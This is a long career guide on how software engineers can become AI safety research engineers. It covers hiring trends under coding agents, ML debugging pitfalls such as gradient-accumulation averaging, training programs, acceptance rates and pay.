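When MATS Research interviewed employers in late 2025, some teams at frontier labs reported that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving toward agents that build whole features alone. Interviewees said senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they could recognize badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone had to rewrite the tangled code later.

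In a training experiment, for example, an agent might fail to delete the extra instructions from the prompts, a mistake that doesn't crash the run. An engineer who has made this mistake before will check for it, but a newcomer may not know to.

MATS Research reports that organizations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste and strategic judgment who can work well with others and direct AI systems. In reply to a reader, MATS added that labs are starting to look for Iterators who can also originate research directions, or at least have exceptional research taste.

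The claim about seniority is plausible, but it rests on impressions from 23 interviews. METR's trials can't confirm it, because they enrolled experienced developers (a median of ten years in the follow-up) and had no junior comparison group. The 2025 trial suggests that experience can reduce the benefit, since an expert who knows a project well may fix a problem faster than they can explain it to an agent.

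Hiring since mid-2026 gives only weak evidence about what is left for engineers. Farquhar and Shah's July post shows that engineering skill still mattered at Google DeepMind even with agents. The June snapshot shows few entry-level jobs, as MATS's interviewees would predict, but a count from a single day can't show a decline, and the shortage of supervisors could explain the scarcity even if AI had no effect.

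If employers stop hiring junior engineers, they may run short of senior ones later. Many engineers learned to recognize bad code by writing a lot of it and dealing with the problems it caused. Some of Anthropic's staff worried that relying on Claude would weaken the skills they needed to supervise it. An organization that hires only experienced engineers can avoid this shortage for a few years, as long as another employer is still training junior ones.

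### Is each engineer worth more or less?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues that automating part of a job often increases pay and employment, at least at first. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, he gave the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analyzing images. AI that speeds up this part might make them 20% or 30% more productive overall, and hospitals employ more of them than before. Similarly, an employer may hire more salespeople once AI helps each of them bring in more than their salary.

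Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works. Researchers often run several agents at once, and some use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them. At that price, a company has good reason to pay for someone who gives agents the right work and notices early when they go wrong.

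But engineers may fare worse than radiologists. Coding is probably a larger share of their job than image analysis is of a radiologist's, and a safety team may not be able to use much more code. The team described earlier had ideas for ten projects, supervision for five and engineers for three. If agents let each engineer handle two projects instead of one, the three engineers could handle six. The team could still supervise only five, so hiring a fourth engineer would not let it run more projects.

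| What a fourth engineer adds | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team can supervise 5 projects | 1 project | Nothing |
| Team can supervise 10 projects | 1 project | 2 projects |

The same agents double the value of a new engineer in one team and eliminate it in the other. Many nonprofits are probably closer to the first row because they are already short of supervisors. A lab with many experienced researchers and many experiments to run may be closer to the second, unless it runs out of computing power first.

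### Will agents take over the checking too?

People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but some forecasters expect that to end soon. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this unsurprising and alarming, though he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

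Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. As recently as August, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If any of these dates is close to right, an engineer who spends two years retraining to direct coding agents could finish just as that job disappears.

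Agents already do some of the checking. They have monitored training runs at OpenAI and reviewed the flagged transcripts in Anthropic's search for security incidents. But they still often need help with longer tasks. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and models that can't design useful evaluations may also struggle to spot bad ones.

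These results suggest that people will do much of the judging for at least the next several months. They are weak evidence about 2028, because an agent's time horizon could grow about tenfold in a year at the current rate. They also don't show how fast AI's judgment will improve compared with its coding, which matters most here.

Safety teams also have a reason to keep people involved after agents become good reviewers. A model that checks experiments on a closely related model may share the flaw the team is looking for. People can't read everything, but they can choose which results to verify independently, and they can plant known errors to see whether the reviewing agent catches them.

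## What do software engineers have to learn to do machine learning research?

Experienced software engineers already have many of the skills a safety team needs, and a coding agent can handle much of the unfamiliar syntax. Judging whether an experiment's result is right is harder to learn, because many mistakes don't crash the program.

### What carries over from other software work

Much of the engineering behind evaluations and training runs is ordinary distributed computing. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, lists work that engineers could do without deep knowledge of machine learning. They could make an evaluation retry the samples that failed overnight, build a dashboard showing which runs broke and why, or raise GPU utilization from 30% to 90%, which might cut a three-day experiment to one day.

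Software engineers can use their experience with large shared codebases in machine learning research. When DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) recruited for its safety teams in May 2022, it didn't expect software engineers to know any machine learning, but it wanted them to have written high-performance code and worked in large codebases with many other people.

Testing skills carry over less well, because a test needs a known right answer. An engineer can work out by hand what a payroll program should pay someone, but not what loss a model should reach after 1,000 training steps. Engineers often have to compare the outputs of two programs that should agree instead. Many will have done this before when replacing an old system.

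### PyTorch and numerical computing

Most research code uses PyTorch, a Python library that stores numbers in grids called tensors. When two tensors have different shapes, PyTorch may expand them to match instead of raising an error, which can hide mistakes. Suppose an engineer wants to compare 100 predictions with 100 correct answers, but the predictions are in a row and the answers are in a column. PyTorch compares every prediction with every answer, 10,000 comparisons in all, and returns the average. If half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", every model scores exactly 50%, including a perfect one. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a real bug in which accuracy was calculated on mismatched shapes.

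PyTorch records each calculation so that it can work out how every weight affected the loss. If the code turns a tensor into an ordinary Python number along the way, the record breaks there, and the weights used to compute that number stop being updated while the rest of the model continues to train.

Numbers on a GPU are also less exact than most programmers expect. Many models use a 2-byte format called bfloat16, which can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A program that counts tokens by adding 1 in this format gets stuck at 256. *Ekka* (2026) analyzes 70 silent errors in software for running language models and attributes about a fifth of the causes to numerical precision rather than mistakes in the program's logic.

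### Why machine learning bugs are hard to see

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) uses the term "silent bug" for a mistake with no immediate or obvious symptoms. The best-known recent example, an averaging mistake in several widely used training libraries, became public in October 2024.

The mistake is in gradient accumulation, a way to save memory. A gradient lists how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If a batch is too big for the GPU, the software splits it into mini-batches, calculates a gradient for each, adds them up, and only then updates the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

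Suppose a batch consists of two mini-batches. One has 10 tokens and an average loss of 2.0, and the other has 90 tokens and an average loss of 1.0. The faulty libraries averaged the two averages:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The correct loss is the average over all 100 tokens:

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

The code doesn't crash, and a loss of 1.5 is ordinary. But each token in the shorter mini-batch has nine times as much influence on the weights as each token in the longer one. If a safety team were training a model on short refusals and long helpful answers, the refusals would count for too much. The model might start refusing harmless requests, and the team would probably blame its data.

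In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) describe how they tracked down the mistake for their training library, Unsloth. One person had noticed the problem in 2021 and another had rediscovered it a week before. Daniel and Michael trained a model on 16 examples at a time, split up in five ways that should have given the same loss, but the loss was higher the more pieces they used. The gap remained when researchers added up the gradients in a more precise format, which counted against the popular theory that rounding errors caused it. When Daniel and Michael removed the division from the calculation, the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause. The fix is to count the tokens in all the mini-batches first and divide once. In *Gradient accumulation*, part of the documentation for its popular Transformers library, Hugging Face now tells people who write their own loss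 function to do this.

Other teams found the mistake through similar comparisons. Researchers working on *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, noticed that models trained with their own code performed differently from models trained on other hardware and software. They traced most of the difference to the same averaging problem.

According to Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuning libraries inherited the practice of averaging batch averages from pre-training. This gives the right result in pre-training because engineers pack every batch with the same number of tokens, but answers in fine-tuning vary in length, so the result is wrong. Two popular libraries still had the mistake when Limozin and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

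An engineer can't fix this kind of code without knowing what the experiment is supposed to measure. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats weighting every answer equally and weighting every token equally as legitimate choices with different effects. Whether 1.5 is a bug depends on which weighting the researchers wanted.

Automated checks catch only some silent bugs. *torchtest2*, which tests a model before training starts, could not detect 21 of 27 silent bugs from two public collections because they were in the code around the model, such as the training loop or the data pipeline. Expert developers also introduce silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) reports three previously unknown ones in NVIDIA's libraries for training across many GPUs, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

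Ordinary monitoring can also mislead. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes failures from his own reinforcement learning experiments. In one of them, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. An engineer watching only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

### Enough mathematics to read a paper

80,000 Hours considers mathematics much less important for newcomers than programming and basic, practical machine learning. Engineers do need enough linear algebra, probability and knowledge of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, to follow a paper's method. A transformer uses a step called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one:

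Weights = softmax( *q* · *k* / √*d* )

Here *q* is a list of *d* numbers for the current token, and *k* is a similar list for each token it might draw on. The dot product *q* · *k* multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, so it is large when the two lists point in the same direction. If *d* is 64 and the numbers are random with a typical size of 1, the dot product has a typical size of √64, or 8. Dividing by √*d* brings it back to about 1. Softmax then turns these scaled dot products, called scores, into positive weights that add up to 1. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the model takes most of its information from the first.

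Engineers who have worked through a formula like this are also better at spotting bugs. If an engineer lines each token up with itself instead of with the next one, a language model can copy its input, and the loss drops almost to zero. Someone who doesn't know how the model works may mistake this for a great result. The Transformers library already shifts the answers by one position, so an engineer who shifts them again trains the model to predict two tokens ahead.

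### Baselines, controls and noise

A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. Software engineers often compare a new version of a program with the old one but rarely have to ask whether the old one was tested fairly. *SFT-then-RL* shows why researchers have to ask this about their baselines. The usual way to teach a model mathematical reasoning is to fine-tune it on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning. Several papers had proposed blending the two stages and reported better scores than the usual method.

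Limozin and colleagues found that many of these papers had compared their methods with a broken baseline. Besides the averaging mistake, a bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, also affected the baseline. When engineers saved GPU memory by moving part of the work to the main processor, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradients from the first mini-batch. If each batch was split into eight, the model learned from only an eighth of the data. The new methods ran on different software, so the bug weakened only the baseline.

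To find out how much each bug mattered, they fixed one at a time, then both, and trained three models for each version.

| Version of the fine-tuning software | Average score | Spread between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Separate software, as a control | 53.8 | 0.1 |

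Because they fixed the two bugs separately, they could tell that nearly all of the improvement came from the DeepSpeed fix. The control in the last row shows that the repaired software agrees with a program that other people wrote independently.

The table is also good practice in judging noise. Fixing the averaging alone added 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so three runs aren't enough to show that it helped. When the DeepSpeed bug was already fixed, fixing the averaging added 0.6 points with less variation between runs, which is better evidence but still not conclusive. The DeepSpeed fix added 5.1 points, far too many to be noise. The averaging mistake had only a small effect on the final model in this experiment, so it is famous partly because so many people made it.

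With the bugs fixed, the usual method scored 57.0 on mathematics, ahead of 53.2 for the best of the newer methods. That newer method still did better on three tests outside mathematics, and most of the competing scores came from the original papers rather than from new runs. A baseline can also lose because nobody tuned it. One paper's baseline used a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) a tenth as high as in other papers. With better settings for the baseline, the lead of the paper's own method fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

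Small tests cause similar confusion. Verma ranked several models on 36 questions, and the order changed when he used 500. For a model that gets half of the answers right, the standard error is about 8 percentage points on 36 questions and 2 on 500, so the first ranking was very unreliable. An engineer needs to ask how much a result would change if the team ran the experiment again, but doesn't need to memorize the formula.

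### Which code to keep

Software engineers learn to write code that will last, but this habit can waste time in research. Suppose a team has ten ideas, two of which turn out to be worth pursuing. A rough script takes one day to write, and a well-designed program takes five. The team would need 50 days to build all ten ideas properly, but only 20 to write a rough script for each and then build the two good ones properly.

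The rough script still has to be correct, or the team may throw away a good idea because of a bug. The engineer can leave out configuration options, a polished interface and support for other models, but still has to run the usual checks on the data and the result.

Researchers tend to make the opposite mistake and keep a rough script for too long. A script that runs only on its author's machine becomes a problem once colleagues depend on it. A sensible time to rewrite it is when a second person starts using it or other experiments build on its results. Coding agents make the rewrite less work, but someone still has to decide when to do it and check that the new version gives the same answers.

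### Research taste

In machine learning research, part of an engineer's job is deciding which problem should get the next week of computing time, whereas engineers in other industries often get their problems from a customer or a product manager. MATS Research considers research taste, which includes the ability to choose problems well, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

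People seem to develop research taste by running many experiments and discussing them with others in the field. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues), which reports on interviews MATS held in 2024, suggests that experienced Iterators make strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out and know what they will run as soon as computers become free. A newcomer can practice predicting by writing down the result they expect before each run. An engineer who expects a new dataset to halve a model's misbehavior, and finds no change, has learned something about the model or found a bug, but could easily have explained the result away without a prediction.

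Some people never develop enough research taste to lead a team, and many good engineering jobs don't require it. Running experiments faster doesn't automatically improve an engineer's taste. An AI agent can help an engineer run five times as many experiments, but the engineer will learn little from results they don't have time to think about.

### The skills employers found missing

In late 2025, the people MATS Research interviewed named several gaps in technical candidates:

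- practical machine learning, of the kind that an intensive course teaches
- writing code to suit how long it has to last
- finding their way around a large production codebase
- understanding existing infrastructure quickly
- coordinating and communicating across teams
- research taste

Of these six skills, only the first and last are specific to machine learning research. A senior software engineer may already have the other four, while a researcher who has worked alone on small projects may have none of them. MATS warned in 2024 that many developers would struggle in a frontier lab's codebase, and this probably applies even more to a doctoral student used to files of a few hundred lines.

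A research course may not close this gap. MATS Research suggests giving trainees access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would have to submit changes for review and work with infrastructure that other people built. Trainees would learn to change one part of a system without breaking a colleague's experiment.

The interviews don't show how common each gap is, and they combine the needs of different employers. A five-person nonprofit has less use for someone who can navigate a million lines of code than Anthropic does.

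### Two tests of readiness

Anthropic and DeepMind have published rough tests for engineers who wonder whether to apply, and 80,000 Hours still recommends both tests. In its 2021 appeal for engineers, Anthropic asked whether a person could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. In its 2022 hiring post, DeepMind asked whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours (300 hours is about seven and a half 40-hour weeks).

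Anthropic's and DeepMind's tests favor different people. Anthropic's test checked whether someone could understand a huge numerical codebase and change it safely, which many infrastructure engineers could do without ever having designed an experiment. DeepMind's checked whether someone could turn an incomplete description into a working experiment. A doctoral student might manage that and still struggle to work on PyTorch's own code.

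Coding agents have made both tests easier to pass without the skills they were meant to measure. The DeepSpeed repair, for example, moved one function call so that it ran after every mini-batch. An agent could write that in seconds once someone described the problem. Limozin and colleagues did the harder work of suspecting the baseline and comparing it with software that should have given the same result. A contribution to a library is now good evidence of skill mainly when the candidate found the fault and can explain how they proved it.

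Reproducing a paper still tests judgment, but the number of hours it takes means much less, because an agent may produce a working version quickly. That version's score may not match the published one. When Limozin and colleagues reran one of the newer methods, it averaged 46.3 on the mathematics tests, against 50.1 in the original paper. They had used the original settings but also corrected the method's averaging, moved it to newer software and trained it only once. Any of those changes could explain some of the gap, and so could a mistake in either version. A strong candidate would know which explanation to test first and how.

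Google DeepMind has made a similar change to its interviews. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that they mostly care how productive an engineer will be with strong coding agents. All of their team's engineering interviews allow unlimited use of agents, and they expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail.

### How much machine learning is enough?

BlueDot thinks many engineers need to learn very little. It advises them to learn the basics, ask researchers good questions and concentrate on their engineering, and says they don't need to know how to design a loss function. But its article is for people who have already taken its technical course. Its author works outside both engineering and safety research and relied on advice from people who do that work.

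Two Google DeepMind job advertisements partly support this view. The minimum requirements in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) all concern general software development, and experience with language models is only preferred. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) accepts three years of software development in place of machine learning experience, but it also requires experience working with research teams. These are minimum requirements, and the people hired may know much more.

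The counterargument is that an engineer can change a scientific result without realizing it. For example, BlueDot suggests improving GPU use through better batching and memory management, but this can trigger the averaging mistake because it changes how the software divides up each batch. An engineer who had never looked at the loss function would see a faster run and no errors, and so might not know to ask a researcher about the change.

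Rohin Shah made a similar point to Wiblin while explaining why his team needed more software engineering. To put a safety method into a product, engineers have to test how well it works. This means building good evaluations and not overfitting to them (tuning the method until it passes those tests but fails elsewhere).

How much an engineer needs therefore depends on whether a mistake in their code could change a result without anyone noticing.

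| Job | Machine learning needed at the start | A mistake the engineer should be able to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Research interfaces and dashboards | Very little | A chart that leaves failed runs out of an average |
| Clusters and sandboxes | Little | A restarted job that loads the wrong checkpoint |
| Evaluation platforms | Statistics and some experience with models | A retry rule that gives one model extra attempts |
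| Training pipelines | A lot | A faster setup that changes the loss |
| Interpretability software | Linear algebra and transformers | Activations matched to the wrong token |
| Designing experiments | A lot, plus research taste | A new method that wins because the baseline is weak |

BlueDot's advice fits the first two rows well and the third fairly well. It is risky for training pipelines unless someone more experienced reviews the work, and many teams don't have enough such people. BlueDot says that inventing new training methods or leading a research direction takes far more expertise.

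The time needed varies just as much. 80,000 Hours thinks strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs immediately, while MATS reported in 2024 that Iterators hired from outside AI safety can need six months or more of further training. For an engineer who wants a job in the first two rows, studying for six months before applying would probably be a waste. 80,000 Hours advises finding out what a particular job requires before spending hundreds of hours studying machine learning, since people will learn much of it at work.

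## How do software engineers get these jobs, and how often do they succeed?

Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team in 2018 after about six weeks of full-time study. He was a strong software engineer who knew only the basics of machine learning, so he asked Dario Amodei, who then led the team, what to learn. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning and wrote their own versions of the main algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, recommended a similar plan and expected it to take at least 200 hours. They thought engineers who could pass a Google interview might be ready to apply immediately for safety jobs that required no machine learning.

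Organized training came a few years later. Redwood Research had 500 applicants for 30 places on a bootcamp, a short intensive course, in January 2022. It later reported that 28 people took part and that several of them were working full-time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It planned about 40 places for a second bootcamp.

There are many more programs in 2026, but also many more applicants. The programs rarely report results for software engineers separately, so nobody can say with much confidence how often engineers succeed.

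### Applying directly

Experienced engineers should usually apply for jobs before studying, because applying takes a few evenings and may show that they don't need to study at all. The hiring managers who contributed to BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* mostly wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about the risks from AI. For engineering jobs, one example was someone who could make good design decisions about databases and machine learning pipelines. An engineer who has run a large system for years can demonstrate much of this without having trained a model.

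Olsson and Ziegler also advised engineers to contact a team before studying for its jobs, as Ziegler had done. A manager who replies can tell the applicant which skills matter, which may save a month of learning the wrong ones. Managers probably get more of these messages now, so a specific question is more likely to get an answer than a request for general advice.

### Studying with the ARENA curriculum

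ARENA runs a machine learning bootcamp in London for people who want to work in AI safety, and it publishes the material online. The course spends a week each on neural networks and PyTorch, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, followed by a week of projects.

People who took the course in May and June 2026 told ARENA that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. That is about 384 hours at 40 hours a week, or about nine months for someone who studies ten hours a week around a job. They had just finished the course with teachers on hand, so their estimate may be too low. One said the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than speed.

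An engineer can apply before studying every topic. Participants estimated that the fundamentals take 2.6 weeks to learn and evaluations take 1.3, so someone who wants to build evaluation software could cover both in 3.9 weeks, or about 156 hours. They could study reinforcement learning, which participants estimated would take 3.3 weeks, later.

ARENA's in-person course requires a coding test and an interview. ARENA listed seven software engineers among its participants in January 2026, but only one in May, when most participants were doctoral students or already worked in AI safety. Four of the May participants, counting those now in other occupations, had more than a year of professional software experience. ARENA doesn't say how many engineers applied each time, so the drop doesn't show that it has become harder for them to get in.

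Engineers who can't leave a job or family for five weeks have fewer options. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes one meant for them, a 14-week part-time course.

### Fellowships

A fellowship gives people a mentor and a research project instead of lessons. MATS's fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. According to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), applicants must be fluent in Python and have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, but they don't need publications. Two of the program's five tracks, machine learning systems and AI security, should suit many engineers.

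MATS gives less credit for software engineering than an engineer might expect. For summer 2026, it used AI models to score applications before mentors saw them. An unsigned analysis of that round, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives the formula for the empirical research track:

Score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

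Software engineering therefore makes up 0.35 × 0.30, or 10.5%, of the total. On a scale of 0 to 100, raising a software engineering score from 50 to 100 would add 5.25 points to an applicant's total. The same improvement in research would add 25 points if the experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, and 15 if it was only distantly related. An excellent engineer with no research experience could easily score lower than a doctoral student who writes mediocre code.

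Of the 277 people who selected the compute infrastructure track, which may also appeal to engineers, 6 received an offer (2.2%), compared with 107 of 1,683 for empirical research (6.4%). Applicants could select several tracks, so some of those six offers may have been for other work.

Competition also seems to be getting tougher. According to the comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, mentors increasingly value the ability to do machine learning research over knowledge of AI safety strategy.

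### Open-source work and replicating papers

Employers can examine an engineer's contributions to an open-source tool, including how the engineer responded when a reviewer found a problem. The reviewer may also work for an organization that is hiring. For example, fixing a difficult bug in Inspect gives AISI's engineers better evidence of ability than a certificate or a series of spelling corrections would.

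People disagree about how much replicating a paper helps. 80,000 Hours recommends it as practice and suggests publishing the code or blogging about the work. It also advises getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than 100 hours on it. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey thought replications would pad a CV but otherwise interest few people.

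Carey's view is probably more accurate now that a coding agent can write most of a replication. It helps to add a question the original paper didn't answer, such as whether the result holds on another model or against a fairer baseline. It also helps to publish the failed attempts, because they show how the engineer diagnosed the problems.

### Moving teams inside a frontier lab

Labs mostly assign their own engineers to put safety methods into commercial models. MATS points out that these engineers already know the company's systems and production standards. Outsiders can't learn these in advance because they are private. Labs have also seen their own engineers work, which is better evidence than any interview.

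An engineer can therefore join a lab's ordinary infrastructure or product team, learn how the company trains and releases models, do some work with the safety team, and apply to transfer when a job opens. But Olsson and Ziegler warned in 2018 that research engineering jobs outside safety were likely to be more competitive than those on safety teams, so getting the first job may be the hardest step. The transfer may also never happen, and the engineer will have spent those years improving the lab's products, which some people in AI safety consider harmful.

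### What the hiring process tests

MATS (2026) told applicants to expect some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor. Anthropic's fellowship has a similar process that ends with a research discussion. One Berkeley nonprofit gives research engineer candidates a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid work trial of up to a week.

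The coding tests mostly check whether someone can write correct programs quickly. ARENA compares its test to LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles. Many of these tests still ban AI use, but Google DeepMind's interviews don't, so an engineer applying to both has to practice coding with and without AI.

A work test is closer to the job. The candidate might have to find out why an evaluation gives a suspicious score and explain what they would check next. Some organizations suggested to MATS that a four-week trial could replace part of what a three-month fellowship does, because they could assess four to five times as many people. Engineers with jobs couldn't easily take four weeks off for this. Other organizations complained that even three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

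According to MATS's late 2025 interviews, a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate matters most, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. Organizations have few people to supervise new staff, so a bad hire is a serious problem. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

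Software engineers are at a disadvantage because their best references usually come from managers unknown in AI safety. They can partly solve this by working with a mentor on a small project, contributing regularly to a tool that safety teams use, or getting a reference from a former colleague who now works at a lab. Even a reference from someone the hiring team doesn't know is more useful if it describes a specific outage the engineer handled rather than offering general praise.

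### How often people succeed

| Result | Who it counts | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 9% got a place at ARENA, January 2026 | 34 people selected from about 370 applicants | Nine of the 34 couldn't attend, and applicants came from many fields |
| 5% to 6% got a place at ARENA, May 2026 | 30 or 35 people out of 571 applicants | ARENA gives both numbers without explaining the difference |
| 5.7% got an offer from MATS, summer 2026 | 126 of 2,203 applicants | Includes people applying for policy and theory work |
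| 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security | People who finished before 2025 | Leaves out everyone MATS rejected and all recent graduates |
| 25% to 50% of Anthropic's fellows got a full-time offer, according to Rumage | Fellows in earlier cohorts | Counts people who had already passed a competitive selection, and some tracks are not about safety |
| 23% had a safety job at the end of ARENA, May 2026 | 6 of the 26 who finished | All six had the offer before the course began |

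Anthropic reported that more than 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, which is consistent with Rumage's range. The company doesn't guarantee an offer.

ARENA surveyed its participants on the last day, so the results can't show how many found jobs later. In January, four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process. In May, six of the 26 were, in addition to those who already had jobs, and two of the six had entered the process because they were at ARENA.

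The 80% figure needs the most caution because MATS selects people who are already likely to succeed, and some of them would have found a job in AI safety without the program. People who finished before 2025 also entered the job market before coding agents took over much of the work. The data doesn't show how many participants were software engineers, or how many of their jobs were in engineering.

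Other data on alumni has similar problems. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 former fellows but includes only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and its author had to judge who counted as working in AI safety. If, for example, half of all fellows list their program and 80% of those work in the field, the rate for all fellows could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of the other half work in it. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, but the 123 who replied were probably more successful than the rest.

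Low acceptance rates can be misleading in the other direction. If an engineer applied to six programs with a 6% chance at each, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one offer would be:

1 − 0.94⁶ ≈ 31%

The real chance is lower for a typical applicant, because the same weakness can cause all six rejections. It could be much higher for a strong applicant. Many people apply more than once. About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to its *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

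The stage at which someone was rejected is more informative than the overall success rate. Of the 519 people MATS mentors invited to a work test or interview, 24% received an offer. People rejected at that stage have good reason to apply again, but those whose applications never reached a mentor probably need to change something first.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Estimates of the time needed range from none to several years. MATS's 2024 estimate was six months or more of training. One practitioner who writes advice for aspiring research engineers estimates about a year for studying and job hunting combined. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people change fields in less than a year but warns that building the skills can take several years. None of these estimates comes from tracking engineers from the day they started.

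Applications also take time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reported spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on mentor-specific questions, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS also required two references, and it rejected the application. It has since shortened the first stage to an hour or two, and applicants can reuse many of their answers in other applications.

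Lost salary usually costs far more. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, so six months without work would cost about $111,000 before tax. Carey advised against quitting a job unless it would be easy to get another, and Ziegler agreed.

| Position | Pay | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $60,000 |
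| Anthropic fellow, 2026 (Rumage) | $3,850 a week | About $200,000 |
| Research engineer at a Berkeley safety nonprofit | $100,000 to $190,000 a year | $100,000 to $190,000 |
| Median Bay Area software engineer, 2020 (80,000 Hours) | $222,000 a year | $222,000 |

Even the top of the nonprofit's range is below the 2020 median, and prices have risen by more than a quarter since then. The comparison isn't exact because the median is for total compensation, which often includes company shares at technology firms. Still, an experienced Bay Area engineer who joins the nonprofit would probably take a pay cut. The nonprofit hires remotely in most countries, and its salary could be a raise for an engineer in a cheaper city. 80,000 Hours thinks leading AI companies often pay more than other technology firms, including for safety jobs.

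### A distributed systems engineer with eight years' experience

This engineer should keep their job and apply directly for work on clusters, sandboxes and evaluation platforms. MATS would be a poor first choice because it gives little weight to what they do best and pays less. A three-month fellowship would pay $15,000 plus living costs, while the median salary above comes to about $55,000 over the same period.

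Software engineers should show an employer one system they were responsible for, what went wrong with it, and how much they improved it. They also need some evidence that they can work with models. For example, they could spread a small training run across several GPUs, deliberately shut down one machine, and show that the job recovers and reaches the same loss as an uninterrupted run. That might take a few weekends, and it tests a skill that safety teams need.

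If ten well-chosen applications over four months bring no interviews, the engineer should stop sending more and ask someone in the field to review one. If they get interviews but keep failing machine learning questions, they should study the topics they missed rather than the whole ARENA curriculum. If they reach final rounds, they should keep applying.

Their other good option is an ordinary infrastructure job at a frontier lab. They should decide before joining how long they will wait for a transfer, perhaps 18 months, because high pay and company shares will make it harder to leave later. Experience doesn't make moving into AI safety simple. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other fields called it the most complicated career change they had made.

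### A web developer with three years' experience

Direct applications are less likely to work here. Few entry-level jobs are open, and Anthropic asks for five years of experience even for its job building tools for researchers, which requires no machine learning. A few applications are still worthwhile, especially to small organizations that need someone to build research interfaces.

Evaluations are probably the best place to start. The developer could study the fundamentals and evaluations in about four months at ten hours a week, then add an evaluation to the public Inspect Evals collection, where a reviewer would check the work. They could also improve the web pages researchers use to read logs, a task for which their existing skills give them an advantage over most doctoral students. After finishing one or two contributions, they could include them in applications to ARENA, a part-time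 program or a fellowship.

They should reconsider after those first four months. If they don't have a working evaluation by then, or have hated tracking down wrong results, another four months probably won't help. They should reconsider again after about a year and two rounds of applications. If nobody has invited them to a work test or interview, they should take a machine learning or infrastructure job at an ordinary company and stop spending their evenings on applications. Two years there would give them the five years of experience Anthropic now asks for, though coding agents may have changed the requirements by then.

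## Can maintaining open-source research tools be a career?

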